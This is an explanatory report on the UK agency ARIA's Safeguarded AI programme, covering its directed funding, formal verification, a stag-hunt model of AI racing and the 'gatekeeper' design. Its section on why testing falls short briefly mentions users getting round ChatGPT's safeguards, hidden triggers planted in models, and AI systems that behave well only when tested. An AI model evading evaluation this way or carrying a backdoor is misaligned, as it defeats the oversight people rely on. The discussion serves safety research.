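# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: public money for one designed approach to AI safety

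## ARIA and the directed funding of research

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds science and technology in the United Kingdom. It aims to provide mathematical guarantees that AI systems, and the software and designs they produce, are safe, so that people can rely on them where failure would do serious harm, as in balancing an electricity grid. The budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. ARIA built the programme around the ideas of David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", whom it had hired to design it and spend the money. He wrote the plan and ARIA paid other people to carry out its parts, whereas much public research money goes to scientists who compete for grants with their own ideas. The programme already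 offers some evidence on whether this is a sensible way to spend public money on AI safety, a young field whose experts disagree about what would work.

### The agency and its money

Parliament created ARIA through a 2022 Act that gives it unusual freedom from ministers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors it. ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?* traces the idea to DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARIA funds and manages research that others do. Of the money it awarded in the year to March 2026, 38% went to universities, 29% to non-profit bodies and 21% to companies, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026). At the end of that year it had 86 staff and 15 programmes.

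ARIA's spending rose from £30.7 million in 2024–25 to £152.3 million in 2025–26, and by March 2026 it had signed research agreements worth £514.1 million, most of them running over several years. Descriptions of the agency often give its budget as £800 million, which was the government's original commitment, but DSIT (2025) set aside £1.22 billion for the four years from 2026–27. The same plan gave £38.6 billion to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder. UKRI consists of seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK, which supports businesses.

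| Financial year | ARIA (£m) | UKRI (£m) | ARIA as a share of UKRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 184 | 8,811 | 2.1% |
| 2026/27 | 220 | 9,220 | 2.4% |
| 2027/28 | 300 | 9,589 | 3.1% |
| 2028/29 | 300 | 9,791 | 3.1% |
| 2029/30 | 400 | 9,986 | 4.0% |

DSIT treats these figures as a guide and says it will look for chances to raise ARIA's allocation. ARIA's budget is small beside those of the research councils, and Safeguarded AI receives a small part of it, but the sum is more substantial by the standards of AI safety funding. The same plan gives the AI Security Institute, the government's own body for studying the risks of advanced AI, £60 million a year, about what Safeguarded AI will spend in total.

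ARIA also works under looser rules than most public funders. The UK government argued in its policy paper on the new agency that extra layers of approval and review, however well meant, can stifle scientists' creativity, and it promised fewer hurdles. It also expected ARIA to take equity stakes in some of what it funded, but in practice ARIA takes none. According to ARIA's *How we work*, the agency leaves intellectual property with the teams and does not usually require match funding (money an applicant must raise elsewhere).

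### Directed and responsive funding

More fundamentally, in responsive funding the ideas come from researchers, and the funder chooses among them. Suppose a mathematician in Leeds thinks she can prove that a neural network flying a drone will never steer it into the ground. She sends a proposal to a research council, whose reviewers rank it against others that may have nothing to do with drones or proofs. If she wins funding, the question is still her own, and nobody at the council needs her answer for other work.

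In directed funding, the funder decides what should be built, writes the plan and recruits teams to carry out its parts. Under Safeguarded AI, the same mathematician would find a call for work that ARIA had already specified. One strand of the programme, for instance, aims to develop a single mathematical language for describing power grids, software and neural networks, stating what counts as safe behaviour, and recording the evidence for it. She could propose her own way of building that language but not a different goal, and the teams building software on top of it would be waiting for her results.

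Both UKRI and ARIA mix directed and applicant-led funding. UKRI's delivery plan for 2026–27 includes new priority programmes, in fields such as AI and the life sciences, alongside its applicant-led schemes. ARIA awards "opportunity seeds", grants of up to £500,000 each for promising proposals that fall outside its programmes. But most of ARIA's money goes to its directed programmes, each designed by one named person.

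A funder that waits for proposals spreads its money over many guesses about what will work, and it leaves gaps that no applicant has a reason to fill. A directed programme can fill those gaps. But its projects all depend on the same guess, so if the plan is wrong or circumstances change, every team is affected at once. Much therefore depends on who writes the plan and how easily that person can change it.

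### The life of an ARIA programme

ARIA starts a programme by hiring a programme director, a scientist or engineer who joins for a fixed term to design the programme, choose its teams and change its course when they see fit. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, recalled in PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed* that the first question to candidates was what they would do with £50 million of research money to change the future of the UK. ARIA recruited its first eight directors, including Dalrymple, in 2023. Eight more arrived in April 2025, and a third group will start in May 2027. Each director works with a programme specialist, who handles project management, and a technical specialist, who supplies expertise.

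ARIA's *Our team* gives a director's term as three years, though PoliticsHome reported three to five. On a three-year term, a director who arrived in 2023 would finish in 2026, but Safeguarded AI was due to run until the end of 2027. A change of director during the programme was therefore likely from the start. Dalrymple handed over in 2026 to Nora Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist.

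New programme directors at ARIA used to spend their first months defining an opportunity space, ARIA's term for an area of research that it considers important, neglected and ripe for a breakthrough. Dalrymple's was "Mathematics for Safe AI". ARIA then placed programmes inside these spaces. In the summer of 2026 Kathleen Fisher, who had become chief executive in February, announced in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* that the agency would now set seven spaces in advance, so that new directors could start on their programmes from the first day. Mathematics for Safe AI is not on the list, though live programmes carry on as planned. Safeguarded AI began under the earlier arrangement, which left this major choice to the director.

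Inside the space, the director writes a programme thesis, a public document that states what the programme will try to show and how. Directors test their ideas on researchers through workshops, visits and public calls for feedback. Ammann's 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, opens with the three tests that ARIA sets for any programme. The capability it seeks should change people's sense of what is possible or valuable, have the potential to bring very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to come about without ARIA.

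All three are forecasts, and the last is the hardest to judge because it requires guessing what everyone else will do. ARIA had a fair case at the start. It argued in its launch notice, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), that very little research money had gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety. But the case can change while a programme runs. Commercial AI models improved faster than ARIA had expected, and it concluded that funding its own specialised models was no longer the best use of its money.

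If the agency approves a programme, it sets a budget. According to ARIA's *Building for breakthroughs* (2025), the first seven budgets ranged from nearly £50 million, for cheaper AI computing, to £81 million, for an early-warning system for climate tipping points. Safeguarded AI's budget of £59 million was the median. The director then splits the work into technical areas, each with its own goal, and publishes funding calls for them. The first call for Safeguarded AI offered £3.5 million. ARIA calls the people and teams it funds Creators, and it now has more than 200 such teams. According to ITPro, directors have full discretion over the projects they support, with little government intervention.

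ARIA directors keep steering projects after selecting them, a stage at which many grant schemes do little. Fisher, in *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, describes directors as actively steering their portfolios, and Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, writes in the annual report that they need the freedom to scale up success quickly and to stop projects. ARIA doubled its investment in the computing programme with a new £50 million laboratory for testing AI hardware. In Safeguarded AI, it redirected £18 million that it had meant for machine learning. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and supply chains, but let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end.

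ARIA spent £31.7 million less than its authorised limit in 2025–26. It says it does not try to spend up to the limit because it adjusts funding during the year as evidence comes in. That is a reasonable defence, but an outsider cannot tell from the total alone whether a project was stopped on good evidence or was merely late. ARIA's formal tools for telling the difference are also new. It introduced annual evaluations of programmes, and benchmarks for individual projects, only in the year to March 2026, when Safeguarded AI was already well under way.

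### What it means to prove that a program is safe

Safeguarded AI is based on formal verification, which uses a machine-checkable mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. A very small program can show how this differs from testing.

Imagine an electric heater with power levels from 0 to 255, and a program that turns it down. The program takes the current setting and the size of the decrease, and subtracts:

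```
turn_down(setting, decrease):
    return setting - decrease
```

A tester tries it and finds that lowering 50 by 20 gives 30, lowering 200 by 5 gives 195, and lowering 80 by 80 gives 0, all of which are correct. But many computers store a number of this size in a form that can't represent anything below zero, so a subtraction that goes past zero wraps round to the top of the range. Lowering 10 by 20 gives 246, so a request for less heat turns the heater up almost to full power.

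A person who sets out to prove the program correct runs into this at once. The property to prove is that the new setting is never higher than the old one, for every possible pair of inputs. The argument needs the subtraction to stay at or above zero, and nothing in the program ensures that it does. The proof cannot go through until someone repairs the code:

```
turn_down(setting, decrease):
    if decrease > setting: return 0
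    otherwise: return setting - decrease
```

There are two cases. If the decrease is larger than the setting, the program returns 0, which cannot be higher than the old setting because no setting is below 0. Otherwise, the subtraction cannot go below zero and wrap round, and subtracting zero or more never makes a number larger. These cases cover all inputs, so the property always holds.

Unlike a test, the proof covers inputs that nobody thought to try. A computer could try all 65,536 pairs of numbers this small. For the 64-bit numbers of ordinary modern computers, the count of pairs has 39 digits, which is too many for any machine to try, but the two-case argument is no longer than it is for small numbers.

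Proofs about real software are very long and people make mistakes in them, so engineers write them in a form that a computer can check line by line. The checker can be a small program that experts can examine closely, and it rejects a faulty proof no matter who or what produced it. This is important for Safeguarded AI because an AI system that nobody trusts can do the hard work of searching for a proof, as long as people trust the checker.

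The checker cannot determine whether the property was the right one. A program that always returns 0 also satisfies "never higher than before", but it is useless for controlling a heater. The formal statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour is called the specification, and Ammann accepts that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. The proof also does not cover the heater itself, so a stuck switch could still cause a failure. Proving something about the temperature of the room requires a world model, a mathematical description of the room, the weather and the wiring. The result will usually be a probability, such as a less than one in a million chance of overheating in a year. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis aimed for guarantees of this kind for AI systems operating in the physical world, enforced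 by a safeguard he named the gatekeeper.

Formal verification has worked on serious software. Ammann's main example is a DARPA programme, HACMS, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system on which everything else depends). Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, created HACMS during an earlier spell at DARPA, but she joined ARIA long after it had chosen to fund formal verification. Verified software has remained rare because the effort of proving has tended to grow steeply as systems get larger. The 2026 version of ARIA's programme is a bet that AI can reduce that effort.

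## How one researcher's plan became a public programme, 2022 to 2024

Dalrymple had worked out most of the plan before ARIA hired him. ARIA credits him with five years of thinking about how mathematics could make AI reliable. He had also co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. His last post before ARIA was a research fellowship in technical AI safety at Oxford, according to The Gradient's *Davidad Dalrymple* (2024).

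### The Open Agency Architecture

He set out the plan under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a short post of 20 December 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish early work. In the post, which he called an early draft, he wanted to work out how to build an AI system that could help people end the "acute risk period" without creating worse dangers. Researchers on the forum use that phrase for the years when a single careless or hostile developer could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing would reliably prevent it.

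He proposed dividing the work among different AI systems. Some would learn a model of the world from scientific data and help people state their goals. Others would use the model and the goals to make plans, and others again would act in real time. A chatbot does all of this inside one network that nobody can read, but under this plan people could inspect the model and the goals before any system acted on them. The LessWrong reference page *Open Agency Architecture* credits the idea to Dalrymple and the researcher Eric Drexler, among others. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues that large human undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug, already need many skills coordinated over time, and that merging planning, doing and auditing into one opaque process would have drawbacks and only look simpler.

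The plan depended on four claims, which Dalrymple stated as hypotheses:

- People can build a model of the world that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans understands as well as they understand existing science.
- There is a set of features, intelligible to people, such that keeping all of them close to zero makes a catastrophe for humanity unlikely. It is also feasible to keep them there.
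- Developers could train AI systems whose behaviour a formally verified checker can bound, soon enough that a strong coalition would gain by switching to the method.
- Developers can limit how far ahead an AI system optimises, so that it does not fix the future permanently.

He was pretty confident of the time limit and thought the rest plausible. He also expected that if a hypothesis was false, this would become clear before anyone deployed the system, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That makes the plan attractive for a public agency to fund, since the worst outcome is wasted money, but only if someone notices the failure and is willing to stop.

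The plan relied heavily on a particular way of handling uncertainty. Where the evidence did not support a single probability, Dalrymple wanted models that could give a range, such as a 20% to 40% chance that a power line will fail in a storm instead of 30%, and he wanted any safety claim to hold across the whole range. One commenter illustrated the idea with the task of putting two strawberries, identical cell for cell, on a plate and doing nothing else. People would model everything relevant, from quantum chemistry up to plates, and treat the result as a large family of possible models, in the hope that reality was close to one of them. A proof would then have to show that the AI's plan worked with high probability under every model in the family.

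The same commenter identified the difficulty in choosing the family of models, which must be broad enough that any harmful trick fails in at least one model, yet narrow enough that some useful plan still passes. If both are possible at once, a toy example should be able to show it. The commenter reported that Dalrymple agreed and had such an example on his list.

Other readers found the plan far too ambitious, or thought there would not be enough time to carry it out. One of them expected AI to surpass people within five years. The plan was also hard to follow. In April 2023 other researchers who thought the public accounts were insufficient published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a long explanation pieced together from conversations with him. They too called the plan extremely ambitious, but suggested internship projects that could test parts of it fairly quickly.

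### ARIA takes up the plan

Because ARIA still let new directors define their own opportunity spaces when Dalrymple joined, he could bring the plan in with him. Dalrymple (2023) published his space on 23 November under the title "Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI", which ARIA later shortened to "Mathematics for Safe AI". (Since August 2026 it has been part of a broader space called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".)

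The document rests on three beliefs. The first is that ARIA should expect future AI to be powerful enough to transform or threaten civilisation. The other two appear in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. The second is that testing will not be reliable enough to certify AI systems, because they may anticipate and exploit situations beyond human experience, and that mathematical proof offers a neglected alternative. The third, and boldest, is that it will eventually be possible to build human-auditable models of the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. This is close to the first hypothesis of the forum post, but ARIA's version includes the word "eventually", so a programme could start building such models without promising to finish them.

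ARIA said it was publishing its directors' thinking "in real time" and asked readers what was missing and whom it should talk to. The programme held its first workshop in December 2023. Dalrymple prepared a list of mathematical questions for it, and the participants added seven more. One of Dalrymple's questions concerned the ranges of probability from the 2022 post. Two groups, one motivated entirely by AI safety, had independently developed nearly the same mathematics for them, and Dalrymple wanted a single version. One of the participants' questions was whether proofs that the parts of a system are safe can be combined into a proof that the whole is safe. This matters in practice because nobody could prove a national power grid safe in one piece.

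Version 1.0 of the programme thesis came out at the start of February 2024. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* (simeon c, 2024), a LessWrong post, described it as the most comprehensive public account of the agenda so far and said Dalrymple would have between £10 million and £50 million to grant over three years. ARIA launched the programme in April with £59 million over four years. TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) called the programme Dalrymple's "brainchild". He told TNW that the large AI companies relied on finite samples of a system's behaviour, which guarantee nothing about what it will do in use, while a purely academic approach built on formal logic risked having to recreate AI's abilities from scratch. He proposed combining the abilities of the companies' models with mathematical guarantees.

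In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 post saying that the thesis had largely replaced it, though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. The thesis kept many parts of the earlier plan, including the shared, version-controlled model of the world, the AI helpers that turn human wishes into formal statements, and the bargaining among people with a stake in the result. But the 2022 plan was larger in scale. He had imagined one top-level system working for a founding coalition, perhaps for decades, and building infrastructure across the planet. For ARIA he promised a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

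He also designed each technical area to answer a different objection. In the 2024 numbering, TA1 was scaffolding, the shared language and tools, and was meant to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. TA2, machine learning, addressed the objection that provably safe systems could not compete economically. TA3, applications, addressed the objection that no organisation would use such systems even if they worked. This is a sensible way to design research because it defines success in advance. It also made a narrow demonstration on a power grid a substitute for the much larger original goal, which remained in the thesis under the heading "aspirational theory of change".

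### What public feedback changed

ARIA asked for comments on version 1.0 and revised it twice. It had planned to wait until the theory and software were under way before first asking industry for uses of the tools. Several respondents evidently worried that the tools would fit no real problem, so version 1.1 moved this call up to second place, straight after the theory, which meant grid operators or drug manufacturers could help set the requirements.

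The next revision, version 1.2, dates from around August 2024, though it is still labelled 1.1 on the front page. ARIA made three larger changes in this version.

Version 1.2 reorganised TA2. ARIA already planned to fund one large research effort, so it replaced the formal subdivisions with four technical objectives. It also relaxed the guarantee it required. Earlier versions required a proved upper limit on the probability of harm. Version 1.2 also allowed methods that only estimate that probability and converge on the correct value as the computation continues, provided that developers also search deliberately for the worst cases. A proved limit of one in ten thousand holds whenever the proof's assumptions do, while an estimate of one in ten thousand may still be quite inaccurate when the computation stops. ARIA allowed both because it was uncertain whether full proofs were feasible and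 wanted to explore each approach.

Version 1.2 moved the social side of the work from TA2 to TA1. This covers how people with different interests decide which risks are acceptable and whether a system should go into use. Version 1.1 gave this job to the single organisation building the AI, but ARIA now planned to fund two to four social science teams to do it in the open. The change separated the people who set the limits from those who had to meet them, which seems a clear improvement, although the organisation building the AI would still have had its own board to decide what to release.

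ARIA also added a section on international collaboration, with plans for joint workshops, working groups and research visits, and for sharing safety information with counterpart bodies abroad. It distinguished its work from that of the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) by time horizon. The institute's technical work informs policy directly, while ARIA's was meant to open up new options in three to ten years.

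These were real concessions, but they concerned the order of the work, its organisation and the strictness of the guarantees. The gatekeeper idea, the division into three technical areas and the programme's strategic argument stayed in place. That is roughly what one would expect in directed funding, since the director decides which comments to act on, and nobody in this process had the job of proposing a rival plan.

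Yoshua Bengio joined after the launch, so he did not help ARIA choose the approach. ARIA announced his appointment in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), dated 7 August 2024. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He was to give scientific and strategic advice across the programme, particularly on TA3 and TA2. That month ARIA (2024) also said that he and Dalrymple would support the organisation that won the machine-learning award.

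He was already sympathetic to the approach. In 2023 he had complained that developers could not give quantitative safety guarantees for frontier AI, and he had written a position paper with Dalrymple and others on the family of methods they called "Guaranteed Safe AI". His own research aimed to find efficient ways to assure people that an AI system would not take harmful actions. The looser guarantees of version 1.2 suit that aim, though ARIA does not attribute the change to him. He brought machine learning expertise the programme needed, and his reputation must have helped it, but because he already supported the approach he was not an independent check on whether it was right.

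### Why rivals might choose the safe route

An appendix to the thesis explains why a demonstration on a power grid might matter for human survival. Dalrymple starts with two rivals, either companies or countries, each developing very powerful AI. Each can take the mainstream route and build it without restriction, or take the safe route and use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period is over. The safe route is slower and gives up a lot of money in the meantime. He claims that two self-interested rivals could both settle on the safe route if it takes less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way.

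He measures outcomes on a scale where an accident is worth 0 to everybody and winning the race with mainstream AI that behaves well is worth 1. Then he assumes the following:

- Mainstream AI ends in an accident with a probability of 50%, and safe AI with a probability of 0.6%.
- Two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win the race. A safe player facing a mainstream one wins only 5% of the time.
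- A player who loses to a mainstream rival keeps 0.1, if that rival's AI behaves well. A player who loses to a safe rival keeps 99% of what the winner gets, because he expects safe developers to share.
- Money in the future is worth less than money now, by 5.33% a year. This was the US federal funds rate, a benchmark interest rate, when he was writing.

He assumes that if the programme succeeds, safe AI will earn 16.9% as much as unconstrained AI for ten years, then the full amount for ever. With a discount rate of 5.33%, the first ten years account for 40.5% of the present value of unconstrained AI, and later years for 59.5%. As a share of that value, safe AI is therefore worth 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 = 0.663 to the winner, and 99% of that, 0.657, to the loser.

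The expected payoff in each of the four cases follows directly:

- **Both safe:** an accident is very unlikely, and each player has an even chance of winning. 0.994 × (0.663 + 0.657) ÷ 2 = 0.66.
- **Mainstream against a safe rival:** the player almost always wins, but half of those wins end in an accident. 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 = 0.51.
- **Safe against a mainstream rival:** the player almost always loses, and gets 0.1 in the half of cases without an accident. 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08.
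- **Both mainstream:** 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.275, which rounds to 0.28.

| A player's own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the rival plays safe, the best reply is to play safe too, since 0.66 is more than 0.51. If the rival races, the best reply is to race, since 0.28 is more than 0.08. So there are two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will settle for the hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so cooperation collapses even though both would prefer it.

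The stag hunt is much more hopeful, but it does not make cooperation likely. With these payoffs, the safe route is worthwhile only for a player who thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to choose it too. A player who puts the chance at 50% does better by racing.

If a losing approach kept half the value of mainstream AI instead of a tenth, the required confidence would fall to 41%, because wrongly trusting the rival would do less damage.

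The programme is meant to change what the players believe. ARIA plots the current perception as one of three points on a chart of the model: the safe route would take 30 years and earn 3% of unconstrained value. With these numbers, the payoff is 0.23 if both players are safe and 0.28 if both race, so they would not even want an agreement. After a successful programme, people would expect the safe route to take 13 years and earn 6%, which is just enough to make the game a stag hunt. The programme's leaders hoped a convincing demonstration would produce a global scientific consensus and so change the game, but they had largely given up that hope by 2026.

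The headline thresholds are slightly generous. If the safe route earns 5% of unconstrained value, the situation remains a stag hunt for about 14 years, and for it to last the full 15 the safe route has to earn nearly 9%. The difference is minor, since a successful programme was supposed to do better than either. In the Future of Life Institute interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025), Dalrymple said that rivals could hold off full superintelligence for about 12 years even at ordinary economic discount rates.

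### How much depends on the risk of an accident

The 50% risk of an accident matters far more. Dalrymple calls this figure "minimally confident", and explains in a footnote that one half is equally far from both certainties, so it suits someone who knows only that there will or won't be an accident. He did not estimate it from evidence about AI. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but few people who make decisions about AI would say they know so little. Many think the risk is much lower, and some think it is higher.

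Changing only this number, and keeping the others, gives the following:

| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Both safe | Mainstream against safe | Safe against mainstream | Both mainstream | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.33 | Stag hunt |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | No conflict |

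When the risk from mainstream AI is 10%, each player does better by racing whatever the rival does, so both race and get 0.50, though they would each get 0.66 if both chose safety. Above about 34%, the game becomes a stag hunt, because a player whose rival chooses safety does better by choosing it too. At 40%, though, a player would need to be 82% sure that the rival will choose safety before doing the same. Above about 93%, each player would choose safety even if the rival raced.

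Dalrymple's appendix shows that the type of game changes with the accident risk, but his chart uses a discount rate of 1% a year, a figure meant for the distant future. At such a low rate, ten lean years matter much less, and the stag hunt starts at a risk of about 9%. So the argument works for a government that takes the long view and sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but not for a company that sees the same chance and has to earn a commercial return. In the interview, he suggested that people might come to accept lower discount rates for AI, as they have begun to for climate change.

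If mainstream AI carries a 50% risk, the game is still a stag hunt even when the safe route has an accident risk of up to about 24%. Critics who doubt that anyone can prove a 0.6% bound therefore do not refute the strategic case. Its supporters instead have to persuade people who think mainstream development is already fairly safe.

### What the model leaves out

Dalrymple presented this as the simplest possible model and claimed only that its conclusion followed from plausible assumptions. Some of the model's omissions are harmless, but others affect whether its conclusion could guide anyone.

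The model assumes that both players agree about the risk. If one instead puts it at 50% and the other at 10%, the second will race whatever the first does. The first, knowing this, gets 0.08 by being safe and 0.28 by racing, so it races too. One confident rival is enough to undo the arrangement, and with several leading companies in more than one country, it is less likely that all of them are worried enough than that any two are.

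The players also choose once, at the same time, and keep to that choice for a decade. Real rivals would watch each other and could change their minds. That could help, since a player might start cautiously and race only if the other did. It could also hurt, because a player who secretly switched to the mainstream route in year eight might win everything. Dalrymple wanted the programme to address this by making its TA1 tools open, so that countries could check the proof certificates of each other's AI systems. But a certificate shows only that a particular system obeys its specification, not that its owner has no other system elsewhere.

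The model also leaves out misuse, except that losing to a mainstream rival costs a player 90% of the value. A safe system that does what a malicious owner specified counts as a success. This is an odd omission because the thesis warns that a successful TA2 would make AI substantially easier to misuse, and ARIA planned strict secrecy around that work for this reason. The model similarly assumes that the winner of a safe race shares nearly everything with the loser. Securing this would be one of the hardest parts of any real agreement, and without the assumption the value of both players being safe would be much less certain.

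## The gatekeeper design of 2024

The strategic case assumes that developers could build powerful AI systems with a known and very low risk of accident. Most of the 2024 thesis is about how to build such systems. In its public summary of the programme, ARIA compared the numerical guarantees it wanted for AI with those people already rely on in nuclear power and air travel.

### Why testing was not enough

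Developers rely heavily on two methods to decide whether to release a new model. In an evaluation, they ask the model a fixed set of questions, sample its answers, and release it if the share of unsafe answers is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled people try to get the worst possible output from the model, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing serious.

ARIA accepted that these methods help, but argued that they can reveal problems and not rule them out. A clean evaluation result gives little confidence because users will write prompts that the evaluation didn't include. Users also build software around models, for instance by feeding one answer into the next question, and the number of possible arrangements grows even faster than the number of possible prompts. Red-teamers are more inventive, but each test takes a person's time, so they cannot try everything.

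*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. The paper adds that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that testers who didn't know the trigger would find it extremely hard to detect.

Testing can still show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a serious failure is below 1 in 10,000 if a system completes about 30,000 independent trials without one. But this applies only to conditions like those in the trials. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, human drivers might get used to a self-driving car and start driving more aggressively around it. Its record of a million safe miles would then no longer be a good guide. The problem is worse if an AI system can tell a test from real use and behaves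 well only in the test.

ARIA wanted a guarantee that, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most some small percentage. The trajectory is the whole course of events that follows, such as an afternoon on the power grid, not just the system's answer. What follows from each starting condition still depends on chance, but the guarantee covers every condition in the family, not just a sample. No one can test infinitely many conditions, but a proof can cover them all, as the two-case proof about the heater covered every pair of numbers.

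This means people have to trust the family of conditions rather than the sample. If the family leaves out something that happens in real life, the guarantee does not cover it, so the design starts with people describing the world.

### Writing the world model

The gatekeeper is a workflow as well as a safeguard. Developers start with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and make several copies of it. They train some copies to help people write the world model and the specification, another to search for proofs, and another to become the autonomous system that will do the job. In ARIA's diagram of the workflow, the copies that advise people are roughly human level, but the autonomous system can be strongly superhuman. This makes sense because people have to judge the advice themselves, while a checker can test a proof about the autonomous system.

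Without a world model, engineers can only state properties of a system's inputs and outputs. They can require, for example, that a tiny change to an image should not change the label a network gives it. But an instruction to a power station causes harm only through its effects on the grid, so a specification about harm needs a description of what follows from each instruction. This would include how demand changes during the day, how often lines fail, and what happens to the rest of the network when a large power station suddenly shuts down.

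Experts would write the model with AI assistants. ARIA expected the assistants to extract physical quantities from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, clean up inconsistent data, pull equations out of scientific papers, and propose new equations from data alone. People would review each contribution before it entered a version control system, which records changes and can undo them. Every later proof depends on this model, so experts have to be able to read it.

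An alternative is to make the AI system itself readable and prove properties of it directly, without a separate model of its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues think the surroundings may often be simpler than the system, just as the rules of chess are much less complicated than a strategy for playing it well. They accept that the better approach may differ between fields and that only experience will settle it.

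### One language for many sciences

Different fields use different mathematics. Engineers describe the flow of power with differential equations, while other specialists use Markov processes, in which a system moves at random from one state to another, or Petri nets, which are diagrams of events that consume and produce resources. ARIA listed these and several other families to combine in one modelling language. The list includes large language models, treated as programs that produce text at random, because the proof also covers the AI controller.

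ARIA wanted a single language because harm can cross the boundaries between fields. In its example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, and a vaccine research programme changes the course of the epidemic. If separate teams model the grid and the disease in incompatible languages, it is hard to prove anything about both together. A common language could also let one proof checker serve every application.

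ARIA's language was meant to work like differential equations, which contain no facts about planets or power lines but can describe either. It would do this on a larger scale, with AI and human experts supplying the facts. Dalrymple did not want to write a list of everything in the world and how it is connected. Earlier AI researchers had tried to program such knowledge by hand, and he cited *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argues that the world is endlessly complex and that researchers should build general methods for discovering that complexity rather than program it in themselves.

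A language that could express almost anything was one of the most ambitious parts of the design. Special-purpose languages are often easier to reason about because they can express less, so a more general language may make proofs harder to find. ARIA hoped to deal with this by dividing a large problem into smaller pieces that existing proof techniques could handle.

The language also had to handle two kinds of uncertainty. People can express Bayesian uncertainty as a probability, such as a 10% chance of high winds tomorrow based on many similar days. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people have no good basis for a single probability, so Dalrymple's 2022 post used ranges. ARIA argued that Knightian uncertainty is unavoidable because there is no natural way to assign probabilities to some sets of possibilities.

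A grid operator could estimate how many people will switch on a kettle at half-time in a football match, but would struggle to put a probability on a particular sabotage plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and making the verifier confirm that the system is safe for each of them. This also keeps the model readable, since a program that predicted people accurately would be a very advanced AI that is hard to inspect. The drawback is that a large set includes some very bad behaviour, and a system that has to be safe against all of it may not be able to do much.

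### Setting the specification

People affected by the system would then decide which risks they accept. In the workflow they discuss risks and benefits with the help of an AI assistant, which turns their conclusions into formal statements. These go into the same version control system as the world model, and people review them in the same way. ARIA gave one example of what a statement might look like:

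```
E over ω ~ Ω of (
    there exists v in V such that
        Harmed(v) in WorldModel(S → AIController)(ω)
        and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(S → DoNothing)(ω)
) < 1/10,000
```

In words, the chance that the AI controller harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. The symbols work as follows:

- **ω** is one complete way in which all the unknowns could turn out, such as the weather and every equipment fault. **Ω** is the distribution of probabilities over these possibilities.
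- **S** is an empty slot in the world model for whatever is in control. **WorldModel(S → AIController)(ω)** is the course of events when the AI controller fills the slot and the unknowns turn out as ω. The second line of the comparison runs the same ω again with a controller that does nothing.
- **V** is the set of people, and **Harmed(v)** is true if the person v comes to harm. Somebody has to define harm for each application.
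- **E** is an average over all the possibilities. Because the statement inside is either true or false, the average is simply the probability that it is true.

The comparison is counterfactual, meaning that it is with what would have happened without the AI. If lightning would have injured a man whether or not the AI was running, his injury does not count against the AI. But if a controller's mistake cuts the power to his ventilator, any resulting injury counts if the power would have stayed on without the AI.

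The formula's limit applies to the whole population at once, so it is very strict in a country of millions. Benefits do not offset harms, so a controller that prevents a thousand injuries and causes one still counts as having harmed somebody. The formula also does not specify how long the period lasts, which matters because a risk of 1 in 10,000 a day adds up to about 3.6% a year.

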